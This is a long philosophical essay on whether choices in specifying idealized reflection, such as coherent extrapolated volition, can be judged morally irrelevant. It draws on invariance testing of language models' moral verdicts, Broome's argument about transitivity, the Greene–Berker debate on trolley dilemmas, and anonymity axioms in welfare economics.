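# Which choices in specifying idealized reflection can be called morally irrelevant?

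## What is being evaluated, and what is a specification choice?

Idealized values are the values a person or group would hold after a stated process of improved reflection, for example with more information, more time, or a better grasp of their own motives. Philosophers have long used something like them as a standard for what people ought to value. The entry on idealized values at the discussion site LessWrong lists three closely related ideas. The first is reflective equilibrium, John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. The second is John Harsanyi and Peter Railton's ideal advisor theory, on which what is good for you is roughly what a fully informed version of you would recommend. The third is Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, on which a word like "right" gets its meaning from its role in the moral beliefs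 people would settle on after enough debate.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an everyday example that is easy to accept. A friend asks you for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it after looking inside. Other cases are harder. One person wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another campaigns to outlaw green shoes, apparently out of kindness, but would stop after seeing how much of the motive was bitterness.

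The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended this idea to all of humanity. He wanted to know what goal to give an AI so powerful that its goal would determine the future. He didn't trust himself or anyone else to write that goal down, so he proposed that the AI work it out from people. It would model the mind of every living human (six billion at the time, a boundary that its defenders justify by fairness and simplicity). It would ask what each person would want with more knowledge, faster thought and more of the character they wish they had, let these improved people influence one another as they grew, and look for agreement. The AI would act on the improved wishes where they agreed strongly and leave the matter open where they didn't. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them,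 so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

Yudkowsky called this procedure "the dynamic" and acknowledged that the name guarantees nothing, since it could also be applied to a process that replaces a man with a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves. He meant the dynamic only as a starting point, to be used first to find out what procedure people would prefer. More than twenty years later, *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the proposal as a historical precursor and declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. The proposal is still a useful example because Yudkowsky openly wants an output that he cannot describe.

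### Why nobody can mark the answer

No independent list of correct values exists to check the result against, and waiting will not produce one, because the process itself defines what counts as correct. Yudkowsky defines the right answer as whatever reply he would give after all the improvements, then adds: "But I cannot tell you specifically the right answer." Anyone who already had the list could give it to the AI and skip the extrapolation. *Position* (2026) contrasts this with accuracy and competence, which an evaluator can check against external facts today. For coherent extrapolated volition, the test of correctness is still what humanity would want, so checking the result means solving the extrapolation problem again.

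Yudkowsky considered having someone look at the result before switching the system on, and found this harder than it sounds. An American of 1800 would be horrified by much of the America of 2000; he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Their horror would not have shown that anything had gone wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look at their own extrapolated future and despair at its lack of glorious deaths in combat. But if the Greeks refuse on principle to look, they may get a world of paperclips because of a bug that one glance would have caught.

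Yudkowsky's tentative compromise is a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and decides only whether to go ahead or stop. This might prevent an obvious disaster, such as a world turned into paperclips, but a yes-or-no verdict will not distinguish a sound ranking of outcomes from a subtly bad one. Yudkowsky also accepts that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent in this sense, in which case there would be nothing definite to find.

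What an evaluator can still do is compare. Run the process twice, with one setting altered, and see whether the result moves.

### Specifications and their outputs

To compare runs, one has to write down what went into them. A specification, *s*, is a complete statement of the process:

*s* = (starting population, weights, information, wording, order, stopping rule, method of combination, random seed)

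A specification *s* is a list of details about the reflection process, and its output, *V(s)*, is the set of values or the ranking of outcomes that the process yields. Each entry in the list is a specification choice, meaning a detail that someone could have set differently. Because the list includes the random seed (the number used to start a program's random number generator), the same *s* should always give the same *V(s)*. If two runs that appear to share a specification give different outputs, the list is missing a detail.

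| Specification choice | Setting in coherent extrapolated volition | Another possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | All living humans | Everyone who has ever lived |
| Weights | Equal for each person | By current influence in the world |
| Information | Everything the AI knows | Only what each person would agree to learn |
| Wording | Open | Plain speech, or technical terms |
| Order | Open | Arguments for liberty first, or for equality first |
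| Stopping rule | When wishes cohere at a "medium distance" from today's | After a fixed fifty years of growth |
| Method of combination | Balance of strength and clarity | Majority vote |
| Random seed | A roll of dice | Any other number |

The right-hand column could be much longer. A commenter on Arbital's entry invents five people with different claims about the weights alone, including Carol, who is rich and wants influence to count, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter calls these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives.

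Leaving an entry open does not remove the choice. Whoever runs the process must still choose the wording and order of the arguments, and reflection may be path dependent, so those choices could change where it ends. Arbital concedes a similar point about wording. In its example, a person prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. What that person would ask for after learning about such cycles might vary widely with how the helper explains them. The method of combining people's preferences is not neutral either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that aggregating preferences can merely move the normative choices elsewhere.

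When a stated change turns a specification *s* into *s′*, we call the process invariant under that change if *V(s)* = *V(s′)*.

Whether a process is invariant depends on which change we have in mind. Suppose four flatmates send one of them to the shop to buy what they would all have picked had they seen the shelves. What she buys shouldn't depend on whether she writes the list in pencil or ink, but it may well change, and should, if she leaves out the flatmate with the nut allergy.

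Exact equality is also a strict demand, and in practice evaluators loosen it. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight language models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, before and after adding distractions. They then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. Average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The scores are well above that baseline, but a person also had to decide how similar two lists must be to count as the same.

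### One change at a time

Software testers met this difficulty decades ago, with programs whose correct output nobody knows. Their remedy, metamorphic testing, dates from 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with squaring. You may not know the square of an enormous number, but you do know that changing the number's sign doesn't change its square, so a program that returns two different squares has a fault. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the general form, which is that whenever the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. Invariance is the case where the outputs must be equal.

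When Cho and colleagues applied this to language models, they changed only the text being examined and kept the instructions fixed, so that the outputs stayed comparable. An evaluator of *s* has the same reason to change one entry at a time. If *s′* differs from *s* in both order and wording, the evaluator cannot tell which change caused a difference in the outputs. The two effects might also cancel, and the evaluator would then report an invariance that does not hold for either change alone.

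Changing one choice at a time from a single baseline tests only a small share of the possible specifications. Eight choices with two settings each make 256 specifications, and this method tests nine of them, including the baseline. If order matters only under a rule that stops reflection early, changing the order from a late-stopping baseline will not reveal its effect.

Nobody can compute *V(s)* for humankind, so the closest working examples are much more modest. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four language models, all since superseded, assign blame in 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across three identical runs, the models' verdicts varied on roughly 4% to 13% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. That is in effect the variation due to chance, so any other difference has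 to be larger to count as an effect. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is above it.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then added single lines meant to influence the models' verdicts. In one version the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, and the verdicts shifted toward blaming the narrator. The models may have been right to change their verdicts, since a repeated offence is evidence, or they may have been swayed by rhetoric. The researchers grant that it could be either, and the flip rate doesn't show which is true.

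Even the retelling result requires a judgment that the data can't supply. The test's designers hold that changing the narrator doesn't change the conflict, so the verdict shouldn't change either. That seems right to forum readers who readily agree, but wrong to anyone who thinks a person's account of their own quarrel should be given less weight.

We have to judge whether an unchanged output is a fault, just as we do with a changed one. Many of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected require the output to change, for instance when the tester adds a negation, and in those cases an unchanged output is a fault. If someone dropped half of humanity from the starting population and *V(s)* stayed the same, some people would be reassured and others would ask which inputs the process was responding to.

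### What a verdict of irrelevance is for

An evaluator who judges a choice morally irrelevant can use that judgment to diagnose an error, to justify averaging over the alternatives, or to justify picking one arbitrarily. Seeing no reason to care about the choice is too weak a basis for any of these, because it reflects only what the evaluator has noticed so far, and the motive for idealizing was that people fail to notice things. Yudkowsky wanted the process to uncover present-day practices that seem as normal to us as slavery once did.

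To diagnose an error from *V(s)* ≠ *V(s′)*, the evaluator has to hold that no sound process would respond to the change, even for reasons nobody has thought of yet. The change must also have no unintended effects on the case, which is hard to ensure. Cho and colleagues tried automatic misspellings, one of which turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model that then gives a different answer has hardly malfunctioned. When they checked over 900 apparent failures by hand, about 62% were real faults. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes the same ambiguity. A violation means either that the program has a fault or that the relation did not apply to the case, and in current practice a person has to work out which. Kilov and colleagues put the human judgment first by having two experts read a sample of the altered cases. The experts agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

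Even a sound diagnosis shows only that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, not which one. Passing the test proves even less. In about 27% of the test groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the relation held even though the original answer was incorrect, and Kilov and colleagues point out that a model producing generic boilerplate would score as perfectly invariant.

Averaging requires a different claim, that the alternatives are comparably good routes to one target and that their errors scatter around it. An Arbital story, told for another purpose, shows what happens otherwise. Millikan thinks an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, Nannikan thinks 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴, and neither would be happy with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, nor should they be, since Millikan is right. That compromise is the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is about 500 times larger, so "take the average" doesn't specify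 which number to use. With values, there is no comparable measurement to show which answer is right. If one order of arguments leads people to put liberty first and another leads them to put welfare first, blending the two rankings may produce one that nobody would endorse after hearing the arguments in either order.

An arbitrary choice can still make an enormous difference. Yudkowsky proposed to choose the random seed by rolling thirteen six-sided dice, the fewest that can cover a 32-bit seed like the two he prints, and then to auction the dice on eBay. He joked that, depending on the seed, you might end up as ruler of Australia. He did not consider this sensitivity a malfunction, since he thought small things have large effects anyway. The dice are acceptable because nobody has a better claim to one seed than to another, and because the person rolling them cannot foresee what each seed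 would lead to. In a similar example from Arbital, two thirsty friends who like different juices flip a coin, and neither can object to using the coin even though both care how it lands.

So the claim behind an arbitrary pick is that it is fair to the people it affects, and that claim no longer holds once the picker has seen the outputs. Yudkowsky called it gerrymandering to search through workable definitions for one that suits you especially well. He would allow the programmers about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and he would call them incompetent if they needed more.

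## Is calling a choice irrelevant already a value judgment?

An evaluator who reports a broken invariance as a fault is claiming that the altered choice ought to have made no difference. That sounds like a judgment about what matters, which is exactly what we wanted the reflection to tell us. In steps, the worry is this:

1. The purpose of the output, *V(s)*, is to tell us what matters.
2. Nobody can compare *V(s)* with an independent list of correct values, so we should trust it only if it doesn't depend on things that don't matter.
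3. To apply that test, we have to settle beforehand which specification choices don't matter.
4. To settle that a choice doesn't matter is to settle part of what matters.
5. So we need part of the answer before we can trust the process for finding it.

A critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Step 2 is open to doubt because people accept the results of elections and coin tosses without supposing that only important things influenced them. Someone could defend a reflection process the same way, as fair rather than accurate. Rejecting step 4 is more tempting, because if we could identify the irrelevant choices without making value judgments, for example by looking for inconsistencies or running experiments, we could test the process first and then learn our values from it.

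### Why consistency is not enough

Rules of consistency seem not to favour anyone's values. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli to prefer tiramisu to cannoli, whichever dessert they like. Moderate Humeans think such rules are the only rational requirements on preferences. David Hume thought it was not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, and a moderate Humean agrees, provided that the person's other preferences are consistent with it.

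The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that nobody can stop there. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. It concerns a man named Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. He chooses staying home (H) over going to Rome (R), Rome over mountaineering (M), and mountaineering over staying home. Writing > for "is preferred to", his preferences run in a circle: H > R > M > H.

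Maurice replies that we have miscounted his options. Staying home makes him look like a coward when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. So he has four options: R, M, H<sub>r</sub> (staying home after an offer of Rome) and H<sub>m</sub> (staying home after an offer of mountaineering). His choices are no longer circular, because they fit the ranking H<sub>r</sub> > R > M > H<sub>m</sub>.

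This defence has some merit. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, the guest takes the small one so that the host gets the big one. These choices also run in a circle until we include politeness in the description, but few people would call the guest irrational.

Broome worried that the same defence works for everyone. Three options form three pairs, and each option appears in two of them. If we describe each option by the pair in which it came up, we get six options, each of which appears in exactly one comparison. No two comparisons then share an option, so the preferences cannot form a cycle, however erratic the choices are. The same method works for *n* options, producing *n*(*n* − 1) descriptions. Everyone's preferences then satisfy transitivity, so transitivity rules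 out nothing.

Any reflection process can be defended as consistent, because two runs with different outputs always differ somewhere in their complete specifications. Suppose a process puts liberty first when the participants begin on a Tuesday and welfare first when they begin on a Wednesday. Its defender can reply that "what people would value after starting on a Tuesday" and "what people would value after starting on a Wednesday" are different questions. We would reject this defense, but only because we already think the day of the week is no reason to rank liberty above welfare.

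Broome suggested two ways to make transitivity constrain preferences again. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different options if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward isn't a good enough reason, H<sub>r</sub> and H<sub>m</sub> are a single option and Maurice's preferences are circular after all. Under the requirement of indifference, Maurice can draw as many distinctions as he likes, but he must value two options equally when no difference between them justifies a preference. If looking like a coward doesn't justify one, his ranking violates the requirement, because it puts H<sub>r</sub> at the top and H<sub>m</sub> at the bottom.

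An evaluator of specifications can use the same two remedies, either treating *s* and *s′* as the same specification or treating them as different and requiring *V(s)* = *V(s′)*. Both require first deciding which differences justify a different output, just as we cannot judge whether Maurice is irrational until we know whether saving face is a good reason to leave the house. Broome thought that a moderate Humean could not make this decision, because the view forbids calling any preference irrational on its own. The Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where the extreme position is that reason allows any pattern of preferences.

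#### Could Maurice decide for himself?

The philosopher James Dreier found Broome's remedies too strict, and in 1996 he proposed that Maurice's own attitudes should determine whether his choices are rational. The test is whether Maurice would rather stay home after being offered Rome or go mountaineering. He could never face this choice in real life, because someone who is offered only home or Rome isn't offered mountaineering, but he can still think about it. If he prefers to stay home, then he cares about which alternative he turned down, and his choices are rational. If he never noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and didn't care, his choices are not rational.

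Mamou argues with two more characters that this test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice but for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she is so sensitive to the rivalry between Italy and her country that being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she prefers staying home to the mountains, so she would probably fail Dreier's test, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette except that her relief at not being homesick in Rome outweighs her love of skiing. She passes because of how she compares home with the mountains, but her choices are circular because of how she feels about Rome and home.

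Dreier could ask participants about every such imaginary comparison, though the questionnaire would be very long. The evaluation of idealized values would still involve a value judgment, which the participants would make using the values they hold before reflection has improved them.

Mamou argues that Broome blames the wrong theory. Decision theory applies only after someone has described the options, and whoever describes them implicitly claims to have included everything the person cares about. Maurice cannot make that claim for both the list of three options and the list of four. His preferences are irrational if the shorter list is complete, but fine if the longer one is. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences once the description is fixed, but choosing the description requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers have yet to build. He concedes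 that someone could still attack Humeanism at this earlier stage.

This may be enough to save the moderate Humean, but it doesn't help the evaluator, who has to choose the description. Mamou similarly argues that we can accuse people of inconsistency for responding differently to "saved" and "will not die" only if we have already decided that the two phrases describe the same outcome.

There is also a mathematical way out to consider. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the desirability of a vaguely described option is the average of the desirabilities of its more precise versions, weighted by their probabilities. With C for "Maurice looks like a coward", this gives:

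Des(H) = Des(H and not C) × P(not C | H) + Des(H and C) × P(C | H)

The total is the same however finely we divide H, but this apparently desirable invariance settles little. Suppose Maurice assigns 10 to staying home with his reputation intact, 7 to Rome, 4 to mountaineering and 0 to staying home as a coward, and the two versions of staying home are equally likely. Undivided, H is then worth 5, which is less than Rome and more than mountaineering. Yet Maurice chooses home over Rome and mountaineering over home, because each time he knows which version of home he would get. The formula correctly averages the 10 and the 0, but we supplied those numbers ourselves, so we can't use it to decide whether Maurice ought to value the two versions differently.

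#### Treating like cases alike

The moral counterpart of transitivity is the maxim that we should treat like cases alike. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that this maxim is empty until we define likeness. No two people are alike in every respect, and any two are alike in some, so "like" has to mean alike in the respects that matter for the treatment in question. To know which respects those are, we need a rule about who should receive what. Once we have that rule, we can apply it to everyone it covers, and the maxim adds nothing.

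Erwin Chemerinsky, another legal scholar, replied in 1983 that the maxim adds a presumption. Anyone who wants to treat two people differently has to give a reason, which they would not owe without the maxim. An evaluator could adopt a similar presumption and treat every change in the output as suspect until someone explains it. That is a sensible way to assign the burden of argument, but someone must still judge the explanations, since one could cite something as trivial as starting on a Tuesday. We would also have to decide where the presumption applies, because it would be bizarre to presume that leaving out half of humanity should make no difference.

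### What experiments can contribute

Psychologists can discover influences on moral judgment that people don't notice in themselves, so perhaps they can discover morally irrelevant ones. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, and the philosopher Peter Singer hoped to discredit a family of moral intuitions in this way. Their main examples involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. Most people think the driver may steer it onto a side track where it will kill one worker instead. Most also think a bystander may not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although this too would kill one person and save five.

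Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about such dilemmas. They concluded that emotion drives deontological judgments, which appeal to duties and rights, while more deliberate reasoning drives consequentialist judgments, which appeal to results. Greene and Singer then argued that we have good reason to distrust the deontological intuitions but not the consequentialist ones.

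Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, looks for the best argument from the experiments to that conclusion and settles on this one:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is personal, as a push is, or impersonal.
2. Whether a harm is personal or impersonal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this emotional processing responds to something morally irrelevant.
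4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no real moral force.

Berker argues that the argument is just as good without the word "emotional", so the brain scans contribute nothing to it. Without that word, the argument combines a claim about which features of a case people respond to with an armchair claim about which features matter. Greene and Singer both admit that the second claim is a moral intuition, not a scientific finding.

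Even that intuition depends on how one describes the feature. Greene's team originally classified a harm as personal if the agent starts a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. It is easy to agree that harming someone up close is no worse than doing it from afar, but much harder to agree that starting a new threat is no worse than redirecting an existing one. Berker accuses Greene of a "shell game", in which he sorts the dilemmas by the technical definition and then judges the feature's moral relevance by the everyday idea of harming someone up close.

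The definition also sorted some cases badly. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the trolley's path. You can push the tray to swing them clear, but doing so will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing the tray is permissible, although by the definition this harm is as personal as the one on the footbridge.

People who evaluate specifications could be misled in the same way by how a choice is described. The same choice might be described as "the style of the briefing", which sounds like it shouldn't matter, or as "whether people who left school at fourteen can follow the briefing", which sounds like it should.

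#### Greene's reply

Greene replied to Berker in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he labelled a work in progress. He agrees that his argument needs a moral premise from outside science, but denies that this makes the science useless. His example is research that found that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we also have to hold that juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, which no experiment establishes. Greene writes that it would still be "crazy" to say the research contributes nothing, since someone might have been quite sure that race never influenced juries in their state.

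Greene then makes the same argument about trolleys with newer data. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues gave different groups of people different versions of the footbridge dilemma. When the agent pushed the stranger by hand, 31% found the act acceptable, and 33% did when he used a pole. When he dropped the stranger through a trapdoor, 59% found it acceptable if the switch was next to the stranger and 63% if it was somewhere else. Touching the victim or standing close to him therefore made little difference, but pushing him, which Greene calls "personal force", made a large one. Berker had suggested that some people doubted the plan would save the five, but such doubts explained only about a tenth of the difference between pushing the stranger and the ordinary case of diverting the trolley.

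Greene's moral premise is that personal force doesn't affect whether such an act is acceptable. He says that "nearly all of us share" this intuition, including deontologists, and concludes that he isn't begging the question against them.

Greene is right that without experiments, we wouldn't know that people object to a push with a pole about as much as a push by hand. But he and Berker agree that although experiments can show which features affect people's judgments, we need a moral judgment to decide which ones should affect them. That is the point that matters for the circularity, so step 4 still holds.

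The trolley results also leave open which judgments to correct. If personal force is irrelevant, people are wrong either to condemn the push or to accept the trapdoor, and we could restore consistency by condemning both. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, observe that Greene himself recognises that this argument alone does not discredit deontological intuitions. Someone could also keep both verdicts and reject the premise, because they think their reactions show that personal force matters. Kumar and May hold that whether such an argument succeeds depends partly on whether its claim of irrelevance is more plausible than the beliefs it attacks. That is a good rule, but applying it takes another judgment of the same sort, about which of two moral claims we are more confident in.

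#### A verdict on the exchange

In *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, Königs (2018) agrees with Berker about the brain research. He argues that dual-process theory, which says that emotion drives one kind of judgment and reasoning the other, plays no part in the argument from irrelevant factors. But he calls Berker's claim that the argument fails to advance the debate unfair, because the argument starts from a premise that deontologists accept. He credits Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell with noticing this advantage.

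Deontologists can counter that consequentialists overlook something morally relevant. For example, many people think it makes a moral difference if the one worker on the side track is your own child. A consequentialist will answer that kinship is irrelevant. Königs doesn't think this answer disposes of the objection, because a claim that so many people find plausible is still a problem for a theory that denies it.

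Greene tried to block the counter-argument by arguing that consequentialists consciously apply a principle, so their judgments are less likely than gut reactions to respond to irrelevant features. Königs objects that even though the faulty judgments were gut reactions, this doesn't show that they were faulty for that reason. And even if it did, people who reason carefully from a principle can still leave something out, as the deontologist accuses consequentialists of doing.

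### Three different charges

Someone who objects that a judgment of irrelevance isn't neutral could be making any of three charges. The judgment may be value-laden, meaning that it implies something about what counts as a reason. It may be controversial, meaning that some reasonable moral views reject it. Or it may assume the conclusion, meaning that accepting it already commits you to one of the answers the process is supposed to decide between. Broome and Berker give good grounds for thinking these judgments are value-laden, but the other two charges need their own evidence.

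Suppose a school can afford to keep its library or its swimming pool, but not both, and asks the parents to deliberate. An evaluator runs the deliberation twice, changing only the hair colour of the parent who speaks for the pool. The parents choose the pool when the speaker's hair is red and the library when it is brown. The evaluator reports a fault, on the grounds that a speaker's hair colour is no reason to keep a pool.

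This judgment is value-laden, since it would be false if redheads deserved special deference. But it isn't controversial, and it doesn't assume the conclusion, because a process could satisfy the evaluator's requirement by always choosing the library or by always choosing the pool. If the evaluator had instead declared swimmers' enjoyment irrelevant, it would have removed most of the case for the pool before the parents began deliberating.

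Step 5 of the circularity argument is true, but it is less alarming than it sounds. We need part of the answer in advance, but that part may be one that nobody doubts, and it may leave open what we want to learn. A value-laden judgment can also be neutrally defensible, meaning that people can accept it on grounds that don't favour any of the moral views in dispute. The judgment about hair colour passes that test, and so does Greene's premise about race and juries today.

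Whether a judgment assumes the conclusion depends on the question being tested. Take the consequentialist's claim that it makes no difference whose child is on the track. This claim assumes the answer if we are testing whether idealized values include special duties to one's family, but it is merely controversial if we are testing how much weight to give to animals. An evaluator therefore can't use one list of safe invariances for every question.

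An argument can easily slide from a safe premise to one that assumes the conclusion. Greene discusses a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love, and supposes that both have been sterilised. He argues that people disapprove because incest led to genetic disease among our ancestors' children, and that this risk is irrelevant where it no longer exists. Königs points out that people aren't reacting to the ancestral risk, but probably to the fact that the couple are siblings. We could repair the argument by declaring that fact irrelevant, but that is the very fact the couple's critics think is relevant.

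Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, either. Kumar and May write that race by itself is "of course" irrelevant to whether someone is guilty, and readers today will agree. Yudkowsky's abolitionists, who would have recoiled from interracial marriage, might not have agreed so readily that race is irrelevant to whom one may marry. People can also treat a claim as obvious because they have not thought about it much. Kumar and May, like Dabbagh (2021), discuss the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who doubts moral intuitions partly because they can be influenced by the order in which people encounter dilemmas. Kumar and May dispute how large such effects are, but they accept without argument that order is morally irrelevant. That seems right for two dilemmas in a questionnaire, but it is less obvious for a process of reflection that might last for years.

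An evaluator who tests only factors that everyone agrees are irrelevant may not find much. Kumar and May find that, in research on broad classes of moral belief, clearly distorting influences tend to have small effects, while influences with large effects tend to be ones people can defend. The Reddit dilemmas fit this pattern, since changing the narrator had a clear effect and changing the weather did not.

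Judgments that seem harmless one at a time can also add up to an outrageous one. Suppose we agree that replacing one of eight billion participants with a keen royalist should never change the output. Equality is transitive, so if *V(s₁)* = *V(s₂)* and *V(s₂)* = *V(s₃)*, then *V(s₁)* = *V(s₃)*. Repeating the replacement eight billion times therefore commits us to saying that the output would be the same if every participant were a keen royalist. An evaluator could avoid this result by allowing the output to shift very slightly with each replacement, but would then have to decide how much shifting is too much.

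## Is it neutral to relabel people and options?

Renaming a participant, unlike replacing one with a royalist, leaves everyone's wants, welfare and history unchanged. Renaming is therefore the most promising place to look for a requirement that every moral view can accept.

That requirement can't be plain invariance, because exchanging two names in the input should also exchange them in the output. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the last flat in a building. Ann has waited six years and Bob has waited one, and a process of reflection concludes that Ann should get it. If we exchange their names throughout the file, Bob becomes the one who has waited six years. An output that still said "Ann should get it" would give the flat to the person who has waited one year.

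This property is equivariance. If σ is a swap of labels, then:

*V(σs)* = *σV(s)*

Swapping labels in the specification should swap the same labels in the output and change nothing else, a property called equivariance. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys 2026) requires the same of any fair way to rank tied competitors. If the output doesn't mention what we relabeled, as in "whoever has waited longest should get it", equivariance reduces to invariance, meaning that the output should stay the same.

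A process should be equivariant because a name that carries no further fact is no reason to give someone a flat. Suppose Ann gets the flat both before and after the swap. Her wait can't count in her favour both times, because the swap changed it from six years to one. The swap also moved her income, her children and any promise from the landlord, so only the name "Ann" is left to favour her both times.

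Treating relabeling as neutral is still a value judgment. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) class anonymity, their version of the idea, as an ethical axiom rather than an assumption about information. But a believer in desert can accept it as easily as a utilitarian can, because the facts each appeals to move with the names when people are relabeled. Only someone who thinks Ann deserves more simply for being Ann must object.

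Outside a formal model, names usually carry information about people. An evaluator who changes "Ann" to "Bob" in a written case has probably also changed the person's sex, and other names hint at age or religion. If the answer then changes, the process may be responding to that information.

### Moving all the facts or only some

Suppose that Ann worked and has a welfare of 10, while Bob did not work and has 4. (We assume for now that one scale fits both of them.) There are two ways to swap them:

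| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Worked, 10 | Did not work, 4 |
| Complete relabeling | Did not work, 4 | Worked, 10 |
| Partial permutation | Worked, 4 | Did not work, 10 |

A complete relabeling changes people's names but keeps every fact about each person with that person, so the worker still has 10. A partial permutation moves only some facts between people. Here it moves only their welfare, so the worker ends up with 4. Anyone who cares about desert will think this a substantive change for the worse, while someone who cares only about total welfare will see no difference, since the total is 14 either way. If we require a process to treat the two outcomes as equally good, we favor the second view over the first.

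The usual anonymity axiom in welfare economics permutes people's welfare and leaves everything else alone. This is harmless if people don't differ in any other relevant way. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers 2002) describes a model like this, in which people divide a single good and nobody can claim special treatment for their individual characteristics. The axiom isn't harmless for Ann and Bob, because they do differ in another relevant way.

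*In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2002) defends the view that only individual welfare matters in ranking outcomes, but grants that a trait such as being hardworking might seem to justify special consideration. It therefore replaces the usual axiom with one that requires the ranking of the options to stay the same when the other facts about individuals are permuted along with their welfare, provided that facts about society as a whole, such as freedom of the press, stay fixed. This axiom allows Ann's work to matter.

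They then prove that this much weaker axiom still leads to the strong conclusion when we add three others. The process must be able to rank the options whatever the facts are, its ranking of two options must depend only on information about those two, and it must satisfy Pareto indifference, which makes two outcomes equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both. Together the four axioms imply that who worked is irrelevant. A shortened version of the argument, for a process that can rank all three outcomes in the table, shows where desert drops out:

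1. If the original were better than its complete relabeling, then exchanging the names in both would make the relabeling better than the original. The same goes for the reverse, so the two are equally good.
2. In the complete relabeling and the partial permutation alike, Ann has 4 and Bob has 10. By Pareto indifference, these two are equally good.
3. So the original and the partial permutation are equally good, and it doesn't matter whether the worker or the idler has the 10.

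Someone who believes in desert can accept step 1 but should reject step 2. The controversial assumption is Pareto indifference, which does not concern names.

Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference by arguing that it is pointless to rank one outcome above another when nobody is better off in it. They also answer a well-known counterexample from Amartya Sen. A poor person has a welfare of 40 and a rich one has 100. Moving food from rich to poor changes these to 70 and 80, but so does letting the poor person, who is a sadist, torture the rich one instead. Pareto indifference makes the two changes equally good. They reply that our horror rests on beliefs about how badly torture hurts people, which we have to set aside to accept the numbers in the example. That is a fair complaint about the torture case, but it doesn't answer the case of Ann and Bob, whose numbers are ordinary.

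#### What happens to special obligations

Dana has one dose of medicine for two sick children, her daughter Ann and a stranger's son, Bob. If we apply the usual axiom to Dana's ranking of the outcomes, curing Ann and curing Bob must be equally good when the welfare levels match, so it can't matter that Ann is her daughter. A complete relabeling also swaps the family relationships. Bob becomes Dana's child and Ann becomes the stranger's, so a process that favoured Ann must now favour Bob, which a devoted parent has no reason to object to.

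Facts about relationships name more than one person, so we have to change every name in them. If Ann lent Bob £50 and we move "lent Bob £50" into Bob's file unchanged, then Bob has lent money to himself. Feys avoids this in chess by renaming both players in the record of every game. An evaluator has to do the same for loans, promises and parenthood. Words like "my" also refer to a person implicitly, so if we swap Dana with another parent, "my child" has to refer to the other parent's child.

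### Anonymity and neutrality in voting

Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if it treats voters alike and neutral if it treats options alike. A rule that is neutral in this sense need not be neutrally defensible, since people may disagree about whether the options deserve to be treated alike.

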